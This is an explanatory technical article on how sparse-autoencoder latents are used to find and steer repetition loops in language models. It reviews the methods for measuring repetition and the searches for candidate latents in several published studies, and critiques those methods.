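# Sparse-Autoencoder Latents for Repetition: Finding Them, Steering With Them, and What They Show About Text Loops

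## Text loops and how a sparse autoencoder works

A text loop is a failure in which a language model keeps repeating the same word, phrase or passage, often until it reaches its length limit. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reported that models of the GPT-2 generation tended to fall into such loops when they took the most probable continuation at every step. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes endless repetition as a low-frequency failure that occurs too rarely in ordinary training to be corrected there.

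Some recent work looks for the cause of looping inside the model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent or, in many papers, a "feature". Researchers can link a latent to looping by showing that it is active on repeated text, or that the model starts or stops looping when they push its internal state along the latent's direction. The term "repetition latent" covers both cases, so it matters which kind of evidence a study has.

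### Loops of one token, a phrase or a sentence

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

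Loops can be sorted by their period, the smallest number of tokens after which the repeated text starts again. A token-level loop has a period of one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, give the example "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack", where another "Jack" continues the loop. The definition specifies the smallest number because this text also repeats every two tokens. In a phrase-level loop, a few tokens repeat as a group. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, give the example "a b c d e c d e c d e", which has a period of three, so the next token should be "c".

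Sentence-level loops have a period of a sentence or more. Given the opening of an article on a lunar crater, the model that Xu and colleagues trained kept repeating the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." That model used whole words as tokens, so the period is fourteen tokens, counting the full stop.

Researchers define the types of loop differently. For Xu and colleagues, a phrase loop is a group of words that directly follows an identical group, and a sentence loop is a stretch ending in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark that is identical to the stretch before it. Yao and colleagues use only two classes. Their "token repetition" covers repeated groups of one, two or five tokens, so it includes both token-level and phrase-level loops. Their "paragraph repetition" is five copies of a whole answer.

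Much repetition is benign. Names and set phrases recur in any long document, and a user may ask a model to quote a question or restate the answer choices. This repetition can look the same in the text as the first round of a loop.

Models differ from people most in how often they repeat whole sentences, at least in the older evidence. Xu and colleagues trained a model of about 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, which contains over 100 million words from Wikipedia, then gave it 50-token openings and had it continue greedily for 200 tokens. Only about 0.02 percent of sentences in the human text repeat the sentence before them. The model's rate was far higher, and the excess was larger for sentences than for words or phrases. The results were similar with beam search, which tracks several likely continuations and returns the most probable one.

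### Why a loop feeds itself

After the text "I love oranges. I love", a model assigns "oranges" a higher probability than it did after the first "I love", because the earlier sentence supplies a pattern to copy. If the model copies it, the context contains the pattern twice, and the probability rises again. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect.

To measure it they took a sentence, repeated it 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of each token in each repetition. For a sentence of $L$ tokens, the average token probability in the $n$-th repetition is

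$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P(x_{n,l} \mid \text{all preceding text}),$$

where $x_{n,l}$ is the $l$-th token of that repetition. They ran this on 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: Wikipedia text, books, and strings of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90 percent of tokens already had a higher probability than the first time. The average then climbed with further repetitions and levelled off at a ceiling. So did a second measure, the share of tokens that had both gained probability and become the model's top choice. This second measure explains why greedy decoding gets stuck: once the repeated token ranks first at every position in the sentence, a rule that always takes the first-ranked token has no way out.

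The climb also occurred with the random strings, so the effect does not depend on the sentence making sense. It was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding generates such sentences, which favours loops. Sampling probably helps because the sentences it generates are less probable and because an occasional unlikely token breaks the cycle before the effect has built up.

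These measurements come from one 16-layer model, so the exact ceilings and speeds may differ in other models. The researchers repeated most of the text by hand, though the probability of "located" rose in the same way in the model's own South Crater loop. The study measured only output probabilities. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut of copying from context, but they don't identify what in the network's architecture or internal representations produces this shortcut.

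### From the residual stream to latents

All the models in this report are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, and after the last layer the model converts the vector into logits. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Changing it at one layer can therefore affect everything computed afterwards.

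In GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the repetition studies, this vector has 768 entries, but the model appears to represent many more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks do this by representing concepts as overlapping directions in the vector space, which works as long as few concepts are present at once. If the hypothesis holds, a single entry of the vector, or a single neuron, responds to a mixture of unrelated things, and the meaningful units are directions that nobody knows in advance. An SAE is a way to search for these directions.

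The SAE takes a residual-stream vector $h$ with $n$ entries and first encodes it:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned. The output $f(h)$ has $M$ entries, one per latent, with $M$ much larger than $n$. Entry $f_i(h)$ is the activation of latent $i$. Activations are never negative, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero on any given token.

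The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the latents that remain active:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h)\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent contributes, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The difference $h-\hat h$ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make a loss small, in the version of Lieberum and colleagues

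$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(h)\rVert_0.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents and charges a price $\lambda$ for each.

A made-up example with two-entry vectors illustrates the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. Let $h=(2.3,\,1.5)$ and let the offset be zero. Two latents are active, one at 2 with direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and one at 1 with direction $(1,\,0)$. The reconstruction is $(2.2,\,1.6)$, and the squared error is 0.02. With $\lambda=0.01$, the penalty for two active latents adds 0.02, for a total of 0.04. A third latent would add 0.01 to the penalty, so it would lower the total only if it removed more than half of the remaining error. A higher $\lambda$ gives sparser and usually more readable descriptions, but worse reconstructions.

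SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- The early standard combines a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, with an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that this penalty also shrinks the activations that survive.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.
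- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. The number of active latents can then vary from token to token.

Many designs add a small auxiliary loss to revive "dead" latents, which never become active and so waste space in the dictionary.

The loss has no term for repetition or any other concept. A trained SAE is an unlabelled dictionary, so researchers must establish afterwards whether any of its entries relates to loops. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the objective rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering the structure a model really uses is a separate matter.

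### The steering formula

Once researchers have a latent in view, they can test what its direction does. The basic operation is an addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

The vector $d$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient. The modified vector $h'$ replaces $h$ at the chosen layer, and the remaining layers run as usual to produce the next token. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the latent's contribution and a negative one suppresses it. In the made-up example above, steering the first latent with $\alpha=3$ moves $h$ from $(2.3,\,1.5)$ to $(4.1,\,3.9)$. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect disappears as soon as the addition stops.

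Yao and colleagues and *Qwen-Scope* both use this formula, although Yao and colleagues write the coefficient as $\lambda$, which others use for the weight of the sparsity penalty. The same coefficient can change activations by different amounts, because the length of $d$ depends on how the SAE's makers normalised the decoder. Lieberum and colleagues also found that the typical length of activation vectors can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites in a model, so the same $\alpha$ may be a strong disturbance at one layer and hardly noticeable at another.

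### The open dictionaries

Training SAEs on a whole model takes a lot of compute, and the repetition studies rely on publicly released ones. Bloom (2024) trained one SAE for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, lists their exact width (the number of latents). Lieberum and colleagues covered every layer of Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with 256 SAEs. The Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The table lists the versions relevant to loops.

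| Model | Makers of the SAEs | Width | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Bloom | 24,576 | ReLU with L1 penalty; on average 71 active latents per token at layer 9 and 59 at layer 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lieberum and colleagues | about 16,400 | JumpReLU; several sparsity levels for each layer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | He and colleagues | 32K | modified TopK |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B | *Qwen-Scope* | 32K, 64K, and 32K or 128K | TopK with 50 or 100 active latents |

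For GPT-2 small, 71 of the 24,576 latents are active, or about 0.3 percent of the dictionary. For the Qwen3-8B setting, 50 of roughly 65,000 are active, or less than 0.1 percent.

The first three rows are the dictionaries Yao and colleagues used. Their label for the Gemma dictionary, "GemmaScope-res-16k", gives the width but not which of several sparsity levels they used. This makes their Gemma results harder to reproduce exactly, because SAEs with different sparsity can split the same activation into different latents.

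### Why latents rather than neurons

Some explanations of looping don't involve SAEs, such as induction heads, which are attention components that copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and "repetition neurons", whose activation grows as a loop continues. Yao and colleagues turned to latents because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A latent that represented only one thing would be easier to interpret, since a reader could look at what the texts that activate it have in common. Steering it should also disturb less of the model's other behaviour. They used latents from the residual stream, which holds the summed output of all earlier attention and feed-forward layers, so a latent there can pick up a sign of looping whichever component produced it.

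It is unclear how well dictionaries live up to this. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two common defects. In splitting, one concept spreads over several latents. In absorption, a specialised latent carries a broader property that a reader would expect to find in another latent. For loops, splitting could divide "this text is repeating" among many latents, each with a small effect, and absorption could hide it in a latent that seems to be about something else, such as personal names. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that the model has no internal sign of a loop.

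Most of the evidence on repetition latents comes from two studies. Yao and colleagues steered the latents of selected layers in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B and kept those whose steered output was highly repetitive. They then tested whether suppressing these latents reduced what they call the "Repeat Curse". In *Qwen-Scope*, published in May 2026, the Qwen team started from texts in which a model had looped unprompted and picked out latents whose activation rose between a token's first and last occurrence. They used these latents to produce looping answers as negative examples for reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs over bad ones.

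## How repetition is measured

Studies of repetition latents need a rule that either scores how repetitive a text is or classifies it as looping or not. The rule affects which latents are selected and whether suppressing them is judged to have helped. The main studies use quite different rules, so a text classed as repetitive in one may be classed as normal in another.

### A test set of artificial loops

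Yao and colleagues knew of no public dataset of repetitive text, so they built one to compare candidate measures. They made 5,500 texts from 1,000 answers in Orca-Chat, a collection of short questions and answers.

Of these texts, 4,500 are token loops. Each one keeps the first $N$ tokens of an answer and then repeats the next $M$ tokens:

$$(t_1,\dots,t_N,\ \underbrace{t_{N+1},\dots,t_{N+M}}_{\text{group}},\ \underbrace{t_{N+1},\dots,t_{N+M}}_{\text{same group}},\ \dots)$$

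The starting position $N$ runs from 0 to 140 in steps of 10, and the group size $M$ is 1, 2 or 5. That gives 45 combinations with 100 texts each. Each of the other 1,000 texts contains a whole answer five times in a row.

No text in the set follows the pattern of the South Crater example, in which a normal opening is followed by a looping sentence. The researchers also built the loops from exact copies, whereas a model's own loops can drift. The comparison texts are the original answers, so the set tests whether a measure separates a blatant loop from ordinary prose. It provides little evidence about harder cases, such as telling a loop from benign repetition.

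### Three candidate measures

Yao and colleagues compared three kinds of measure. The first is a score that rises with the share of n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens) that occur more than once. The second, Self-BLEU, adapts a metric for machine translation. It splits a text into segments and averages the share of words in each segment that also occur in the others. The third is the entropy of the word distribution divided by its maximum. This ratio is 0 when one word fills the whole text and 1 when every word is different, so a loop lowers it.

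Passages repeated five times differed from the original answers by 0.95 in n-gram score, 0.4 in entropy and 0.1 in Self-BLEU. On the token loops, Self-BLEU varied by less than 0.1 with the loop's starting position. The 1-gram score, which is based on single words, stayed above 0.9 even for loops that began at token 140. It falls as the loop starts later because the loop makes up less of the text, so an intermediate score can mean either a mild loop or a severe one that began late.

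The researchers measured repetition with single words because normal text scored too low on 2-, 3- and 4-grams for the later analysis. This choice is better suited to showing that an intervention reduced repetition than to detecting loops. Longer n-gram scores that start near zero have little room to fall after an intervention, but a low score on normal text is an advantage in a loop detector.

### What the repeat score counts

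The repeat score is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{i:\,f_i>1} f_i^{\,w}}{\sum_{i} f_i^{\,w}},$$

where $f_i$ is the number of times the distinct n-gram $i$ occurs in the text and $w$ is a weight. The lower sum runs over all distinct n-grams, the upper one only over those that occur more than once. Yao and colleagues name the score threshold and the steering coefficient as their two hyperparameters, and give no value for $w$. With $w=1$ and single words, $R$ is simply the share of the words in a text that appear in it at least twice.

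If "Jack" appears six times in a row, all six words are repeats, so $R=6/6=1$. "We saw three small boats near the harbour" has eight different words, and repeating it three times also gives $R=24/24=1$, because each word occurs three times. In "the cat sat on the mat", only "the" occurs twice, so $R=2/6=0.33$. This ordinary sentence scores close to 0.4, the value at which Yao and colleagues start to call a latent a repetition latent.

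Changing the weights does not separate the first two texts, because if every word in a text occurs more than once, the upper and lower sums are equal and $R$ is 1 for any $w$. The score also does not depend on word order. The 24 words of the boat example would still score 1 after a random shuffle, even though the result would not be a loop. A high score for a steered text therefore does not show whether the steering produced a token-, phrase- or sentence-level loop.

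Seven of the eight repeat scores in the paper's case studies equal one minus the ratio of distinct words to total words, instead of following the formula with $w=1$. For example, one answer about the Golden Gate Bridge has 42 words if a free-standing dash counts as a word, and 35 of them are distinct. Its reported score is 0.1667, or 7/42, while the formula gives 14/42, or 0.33.

This second count also doesn't reflect the length of the repeated unit. For $k$ copies of any unit made of different words it equals $1-1/k$, so "Jack" three times and the boat sentence three times both score 0.67. In outputs of a fixed length, a short unit repeats more times and scores somewhat higher, but this difference can disappear if its repetition starts later. The gap of 0.95 on repeated passages cannot come from this count, because five copies of a text raise it by at most 0.8. The paper may therefore contain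 scores of both kinds.

The table shows the measures for the three example texts. Entropy is divided by the logarithm of the total word count, which reproduces entropy values in the case studies.

| Text | Repeat score, single words | Repeat score, word pairs | One minus distinct/total words | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack", six times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| The boat sentence, three times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
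| "the cat sat on the mat" | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

Measuring repetition by word pairs would have avoided the false positive on the cat sentence, since no pair of neighbouring words occurs twice in it. Both loops would still get the same score.

### Where the 0.4 threshold comes from

To set the threshold, Yao and colleagues drew 100 pairs of texts at random, marked a text "Yes" if they thought it was repetitive, and calculated the repeat scores of the texts marked "Yes". In their examples, a text that repeats the word "period" scores 0.54 and is marked "Yes", while texts with scores of 0.35 and 0.21 are marked "No". They acknowledge that the judgement is subjective and that another threshold could produce a different set of latents.

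The text that scored 0.35, below the threshold of 0.4, would count as repetitive by other measures. After the question, the passage "dear god please help me! I am so confused about this!" appears twice in a row before the text moves on. A criterion that looked for a passage followed by an identical copy would flag it. The formula with $w=1$ also puts the text above the threshold, giving 0.49 for the text as printed, including the question. The threshold therefore fits the scores the researchers calculated but may not suit the published formula.

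Text generated without steering is also not far below the threshold, with average scores between 0.15 and 0.37 depending on the model and the type of question. GPT-2 small has the highest average, on enumeration questions such as requests for a list of countries, where a latent could pass by raising the score by about 0.03. Enumeration questions are a natural place to look for loops, but lists also repeat words legitimately.

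The share of repeated words also grows with the length of a text, even if the writing is varied, because words like "the" and "of" keep recurring. A threshold that works for answers of a few dozen words would flag many normal essays.

### Criteria that look for whole loops

Counting repeated words is different from detecting a repeated sequence. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which proposes a new way to discourage loops during sampling, similarly argues that common remedies such as repetition penalties and n-gram blocking act on recurring tokens and miss the sequential structure of a loop.

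Hiraoka and Inui's criterion does take token order into account. They let each model generate text from ten random opening tokens and kept a text if the same run of ten tokens appeared three times, at equal intervals, within 100 tokens. They took the second appearance as the onset of the loop and required at least 50 tokens before and after that point. The cat sentence and a shuffled text don't meet this criterion, and neither does a quoted question, which adds only one copy.

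The equal intervals also limit the loop period. If the copies start $p$ tokens apart, the three of them span $2p+10$ tokens, which must fit into 100, so $p$ can be at most 45. The 14-token South Crater loop qualifies, but a looping 60-token paragraph does not. One-word loops qualify after twelve repetitions if overlapping copies count.

In this criterion, the distance between copies gives the period needed to sort loops by level. Hiraoka and Inui did not sort loops this way; they collected texts regardless of the length of the repeated phrase, which they list as a limitation of their study.

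Exact matching can miss a loop if the text changes slightly in each round. Yao and colleagues give the example of a song list generated by GPT-2 small in which entries 4, 5 and 6 are all "The Godfather". The entry number changes every few tokens, so no run of ten tokens recurs, and the criterion would miss the loop however long it continued. A count of repeated words would detect it.

*Qwen-Scope* reports a "repeat ratio", the share of a model's responses that loop endlessly, whereas the repeat score describes a single text. A few recurring words in a response don't raise the ratio, so it is a better guide to how often users would encounter endless loops. But measuring it requires a large sample when loops are rare. If one response in 1,000 looped, a test of 100 responses would have about a 90 percent chance of finding none.

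### What loop detectors miss

Many steering studies check their outputs with a simple automatic detector and report the share of broken texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined how reliable such checks are. They steered latents related to topics such as philosophy of mind or the statement that the speaker is an AI, rather than repetition latents, and some of the steered text was broken.

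Their detector flags a text if any of three conditions holds:

- the text has fewer than 20 characters;
- the same word occurs at least six times in a row;
- the same character occurs at least 21 times in a row.

"He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" passes because it contains "Jack" only five times. A loop of two or more different words passes the second condition however long it runs, because no word follows itself.

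As a second check, the researchers measured lexical diversity, which is the number of distinct words in a text divided by its total number of words. They averaged this over the texts from each steering setting and divided the result by the value for unsteered text on the same prompts, so a ratio of 1 means that steering left diversity unchanged. Apart from this comparison with a baseline, the measure is the reciprocal of the second count in Yao and colleagues' case studies.

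The two checks often disagreed. In the table, the coefficient is how far each latent pushes the residual stream. Coefficients are not comparable between models, because typical activation vectors at the steered layer have a length of about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama.

| Model and steering | Texts flagged by the detector | Diversity relative to unsteered text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, three latents together, −1000 | 30.6% | 0.95 |
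| Qwen3-1.7B, three latents together, +500, how-to prompts | 0% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AI-disclaimer latent, +500 | 0% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B, three latents together, +200, how-to prompts | 58.3% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B, AI-disclaimer latent, −200 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AI-capabilities latent, +10, how-to prompts | 0% | 1.09 |

The detector reported 0 percent for both the least diverse and the most diverse text in the table. In the third row, many outputs recycled phrases, such as "I ponder on the nature of", without using a word twice in a row. Only 12 of those 96 texts had no repeated run of five words and a share of distinct words of at least 0.60, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Another latent led Qwen to produce words separated by commas, with a share of distinct words of 0.09, and that text also met none of the detector's three conditions.

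The first row shows the opposite failure. The detector classified almost a third of the texts as degenerate, yet average diversity was nearly normal. An average can hide loops if the other texts are unusually varied, as garbled text tends to be. Very short texts also raise the ratio because they have little room to repeat anything.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their cut-offs by inspection and did not calibrate them against human ratings. The cut-off for repeated five-word runs also penalises benign repetition, such as the phrases that step-by-step instructions with formatted lists reuse by design. The researchers therefore rely on the diversity ratio to compare settings.

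Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, cannot replace these checks, because the self-reinforcement effect can give a badly looping text a very low perplexity. When Yao and colleagues tested ordinary decoding methods on enumeration questions, GPT-2 small had a repeat score of 0.46 and a perplexity of 7.66 with beam search. With top-p sampling, which draws from the most probable tokens up to a set total probability, the repeat score was only 0.19, but perplexity was 74.05. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran into the same problem. They required steered text to be at most twice as surprising to the unsteered model as normal output, and the comma-separated text met that requirement.

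## How candidate latents are found

To find repetition latents, Yao and colleagues judged each latent by the text the model wrote under steering. *Qwen-Scope* instead uses each latent's activation values in loops that arose without steering.

### Choosing which layers to search

Searching by effect is slow because the model has to generate new text for every latent. Yao and colleagues therefore first looked for the layers that do most to make a model continue a loop. They adapted a method from earlier work on how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Their version compares the logits of two possible next tokens, one that continues the repetition and one that doesn't. After "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack", these are "Jack" and "Jackson".

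Apart from a normalisation step, a token's logit is the dot product of the final residual-stream vector $h$ with a vector $u$ that belongs to that token. The difference between the two logits is then

$$\Delta = h\cdot(u_{\text{repeat}}-u_{\text{other}}).$$

Since $h$ is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added to it, $\Delta$ splits into one contribution per layer:

$$c_\ell = r_\ell\cdot(u_{\text{repeat}}-u_{\text{other}}),$$

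where $r_\ell$ is the vector for layer $\ell$. A large positive $c_\ell$ means that the layer pushes the model towards the repeating token.

Suppose the difference direction is $(1,\,-1)$ and three layers add $(0.5,\,0.3)$, $(2,\,0.5)$ and $(-0.1,\,0.2)$. Their contributions are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, so the middle layer contributes the most to the loop and the last one slightly opposes it. Yao and colleagues describe $r_\ell$ only as the "residual activation" of a layer, which could also mean the running total up to that layer. Under that reading, the scores would be 0.2, 1.7 and 1.4, and the last layer would look almost as important as the middle one.

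The researchers calculated the contributions on eight prompts, mostly about school physics. One is "Work done is energy is energy is", with "energy" as the repeating token and "to" as the alternative. They define the repeating token as one that repeats the last token, as in the "Jack" example, but none of the eight prompts fits this definition. In each prompt, the repeating token continues an earlier phrase, so the prompts test phrase-level loops, not token-level ones. In three prompts, the alternative token also occurs earlier in the text. For example, after "speed is a speed is a", the choice is between "speed" and "scalar", but the prompt contains "is a scalar" near its start, so either answer would repeat earlier text.

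The contributions were largest in what Yao and colleagues call the intermediate and final layers. They chose layers 9 and 11 of GPT-2 small, 22 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B, and 24 and 29 of Llama-3.1-8B. Counting from layer 0, all six layers are in the last quarter of their model.

This method favours late layers, because it counts only what a layer adds directly along the difference direction. An earlier layer might detect a repeated phrase and add a signal that later layers convert into a higher logit, but its direct contribution would be small. One example in the paper suggests that the layer selection missed relevant latents. Layer 7 wasn't selected for any of the three models, yet steering its latent 20199 made a model repeat the question it had been asked, with a repeat score of 0.74.

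### Steering every latent in a layer

In the selected layers, Yao and colleagues steered each latent in turn, asked the model randomly drawn questions and compared the repeat score of its answers with the threshold of 0.4. They ran the search separately with three sets of questions:

- academic questions with short answers;
- Natural Questions, which the researchers treat as the easy set;
- 500 enumeration questions, which they selected by hand from 976 different questions written by Llama-3.1-8B.

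For layer 9 of GPT-2 small, even one answer per latent and question set adds up to 73,728 answers.

The paper sets the steering coefficient to 1.5 to 2 times "the original activation level" in its description of the method, but to 2 in its list of hyperparameters. These are very different interventions. If the coefficient is exactly 2 and the decoder direction has length one, steering adds a vector of length 2 to the residual stream. That would be 0.3 percent of the typical activation length at the layers Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered in Gemma 2 2B, and 6 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. A 0.3 percent change is unlikely to turn an answer into a long run of "period", as steering one of the Gemma latents did.

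A multiple of the activation is therefore the more plausible reading, but it needs a further assumption. Most latents are inactive on any given token, and doubling an activation of zero has no effect. The search could only have tested all latents if the "original activation" was a reference value, such as each latent's highest activation in a sample of text. Anyone who repeats the search has to choose one of these readings, and the choice would probably change which latents pass.

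The published results suggest that 0.4 was not the search's only criterion. Yao and colleagues give 18 lists of selected latents, one for each combination of layer and question set, and each list has 10 to 14 entries. GPT-2 small's unsteered answers already score close to 0.4 on enumeration questions but average only 0.18 on Natural Questions. Many more latents should therefore pass on the enumeration questions, yet the two lists for layer 9 contain 11 and 13 latents.

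The lists may be excerpts, although the paper presents them as complete. None of the 13 repetition latents that the researchers name in two case studies on layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B appears in the lists for that layer.

The lists also vary with the questions. Of the 164 different latents they contain, 11 are in all three lists for their layer, 19 are in two, and 134 are in only one. If the lists are excerpts, some of the 134 may have passed with other questions too, so these counts probably exaggerate the variation. The 11 latents in all three lists are the most likely to cause repetition whatever the question.

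### Comparing the same token early and late in a loop

The Qwen team started from the idea that a loop reinforces itself, so a latent involved in it should become more active as the loop continues. Their search has four steps:

1. Collect responses in which the model loops endlessly without steering.
2. For each repeated token, record the activation of every latent at the token's first occurrence in the text and at its last.
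3. Subtract the first value from the last.
4. Keep the latents with the largest increases.

A more common approach is to compare average activations on two groups of texts, here looping and normal ones. *Qwen-Scope* describes this contrastive method as a standard way of finding latents to steer. The method is less reliable for loops because a looping text repeats the same few tokens. Any latent that responds to one of these tokens will have a high average on the looping texts, even if it has nothing to do with repetition.

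In a made-up example, a text begins with the eight tokens "Last year a probe photographed one old crater" and then repeats the four tokens "the crater was deep" until it reaches its length limit. One latent responds to the word "crater" wherever it occurs, while another responds to repetition and is inactive until the loop starts.

| | Crater latent | Repetition latent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the first "crater" | 6 | 0 |
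| Activation on the last "crater" | 6 | 9 |
| Increase on the same token | 0 | 9 |
| Average over the opening | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average over the last round of the loop | 1.5 | 9 |

The crater latent's average activation doubles because every fourth token in the loop is "crater", compared with one in eight in the opening. A comparison of averages would identify it as a weak candidate. But its activation on the same token doesn't change, so it fails the same-token test. The repetition latent passes both tests.

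Comparing the same token also removes latents that respond to punctuation. A latent that responds to full stops, for example, is about as active on the first full stop of a loop as on the last. Xie (2025) observed in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* that many of the highest-ranked latents in searches by activation captured punctuation instead of the property the researcher wanted.

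The comparison doesn't control for position. The last occurrence is always later in the text than the first, so a latent whose activation grows with text length would also pass this test. *Qwen-Scope* partly addresses this with a plot for Qwen3-8B. In the plot, a repetition latent rises sharply around the start of the loop and stays high, but remains near zero throughout a response that doesn't loop. A latent that only tracked length would have risen in both. The plot covers one latent and two responses, so it doesn't rule out the problem for the other candidates.

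The TopK design of these SAEs can also exaggerate an increase. If the cut-off for keeping an activation is 3.0 and a latent's value rises from 2.9 to 3.1, its recorded activation jumps from 0 to 3.1. Ranking by the largest increases favours latents with bigger changes, but a search that kept many candidates would include some of these small changes.

The description of the search doesn't give the number of loops the team collected or a cut-off for what counted as a large increase. After the search, the team steered the selected latents in both directions to check that they affected looping.

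### Latents that are active and latents that have an effect

A latent found by its effect on the output may not be active on repeated text. If a latent is found by its activation on repeated text, steering is still needed to test whether it changes the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two properties occur together in ordinary latents. They first listed the 20 tokens whose logits a latent's decoder direction raises most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered the latent strongly. They then took the best-ranked token on the list and calculated

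$$P=\Bigl(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Bigr)\,p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p$ is the token's probability. The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. If steering lifts a token from almost zero probability to the top rank with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. Most scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, and only a few scored high on both. Latents in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and almost no effect on the output. Latents in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between tended to score low on both measures.

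Both searches can therefore return misleading candidates. A latent may respond to repetition without causing it, so its activation rises in a loop but steering it does little. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the latents with the highest activation statistics was suboptimal for steering. Some of the latents this method leaves out are as effective as those it selects. They point in a similar direction to a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the target property, and may be fragments of a concept that the SAE has split. A list of the latents whose activation rises most in loops could therefore leave out useful ones.

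A more serious problem with the search by effect is that strong steering often produces repetition whatever the latent represents. Xie found that adding the same amount at every token often made the model repeat a single word. Arad and colleagues give two examples from Gemma 2. A latent in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. With a high coefficient, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes words for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a moderate strength it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, and at a high strength it produced a long run of "hair". Both repetitive outputs would score far above 0.4, though neither latent has an evident connection to repetition.

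Phrase-level repetition can arise in the same way. Steering a latent associated with the word "contact" produced "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses". Repetitive output from steering therefore doesn't show that the latent would be active in a natural loop.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues steered randomly chosen latents from outside their selection. This hardly changed the repeat score, so the coefficient was not high enough to make every latent cause loops. However, these latents had already failed the 0.4 test, so a low score was expected. The comparison doesn't distinguish latents that take part in natural loops from latents whose direction happens to overwhelm the choice of the next word.

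Choosing layers 22 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B makes this confusion more likely, because they are in the part of the model where Arad and colleagues found high output scores and input scores near zero. Many latents there strongly promote particular words, and a search by effect will tend to pick them. The Gemma latent that led to the run of "period" is labeled "phrases related to durations and periods of time", so it may work like the "hair" latent.

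These scores depend on a fixed list of tokens, so they can't show how many repetition latents are both active and effective. A latent that made the model copy its context would promote "Jack" in one text and "crater" in another, so no list of 20 tokens would describe it. It could score near zero on both measures and still cause loops. Measuring the overlap would require running both searches on the same dictionary, but the two studies have no model in common.

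Each search also misses some latents altogether:

- The search by effect steers one latent at a time, so it can miss repetition that the SAE has split among several weak latents. A latent that strengthens copying may also do little in an answer that has nothing to copy yet.
- The search by activation compares only the first and last occurrence of a token. A latent that is active in the second and third rounds, when the loop is forming, and inactive later shows no increase. This latent might matter more for preventing loops than one that rises once the model is already stuck.

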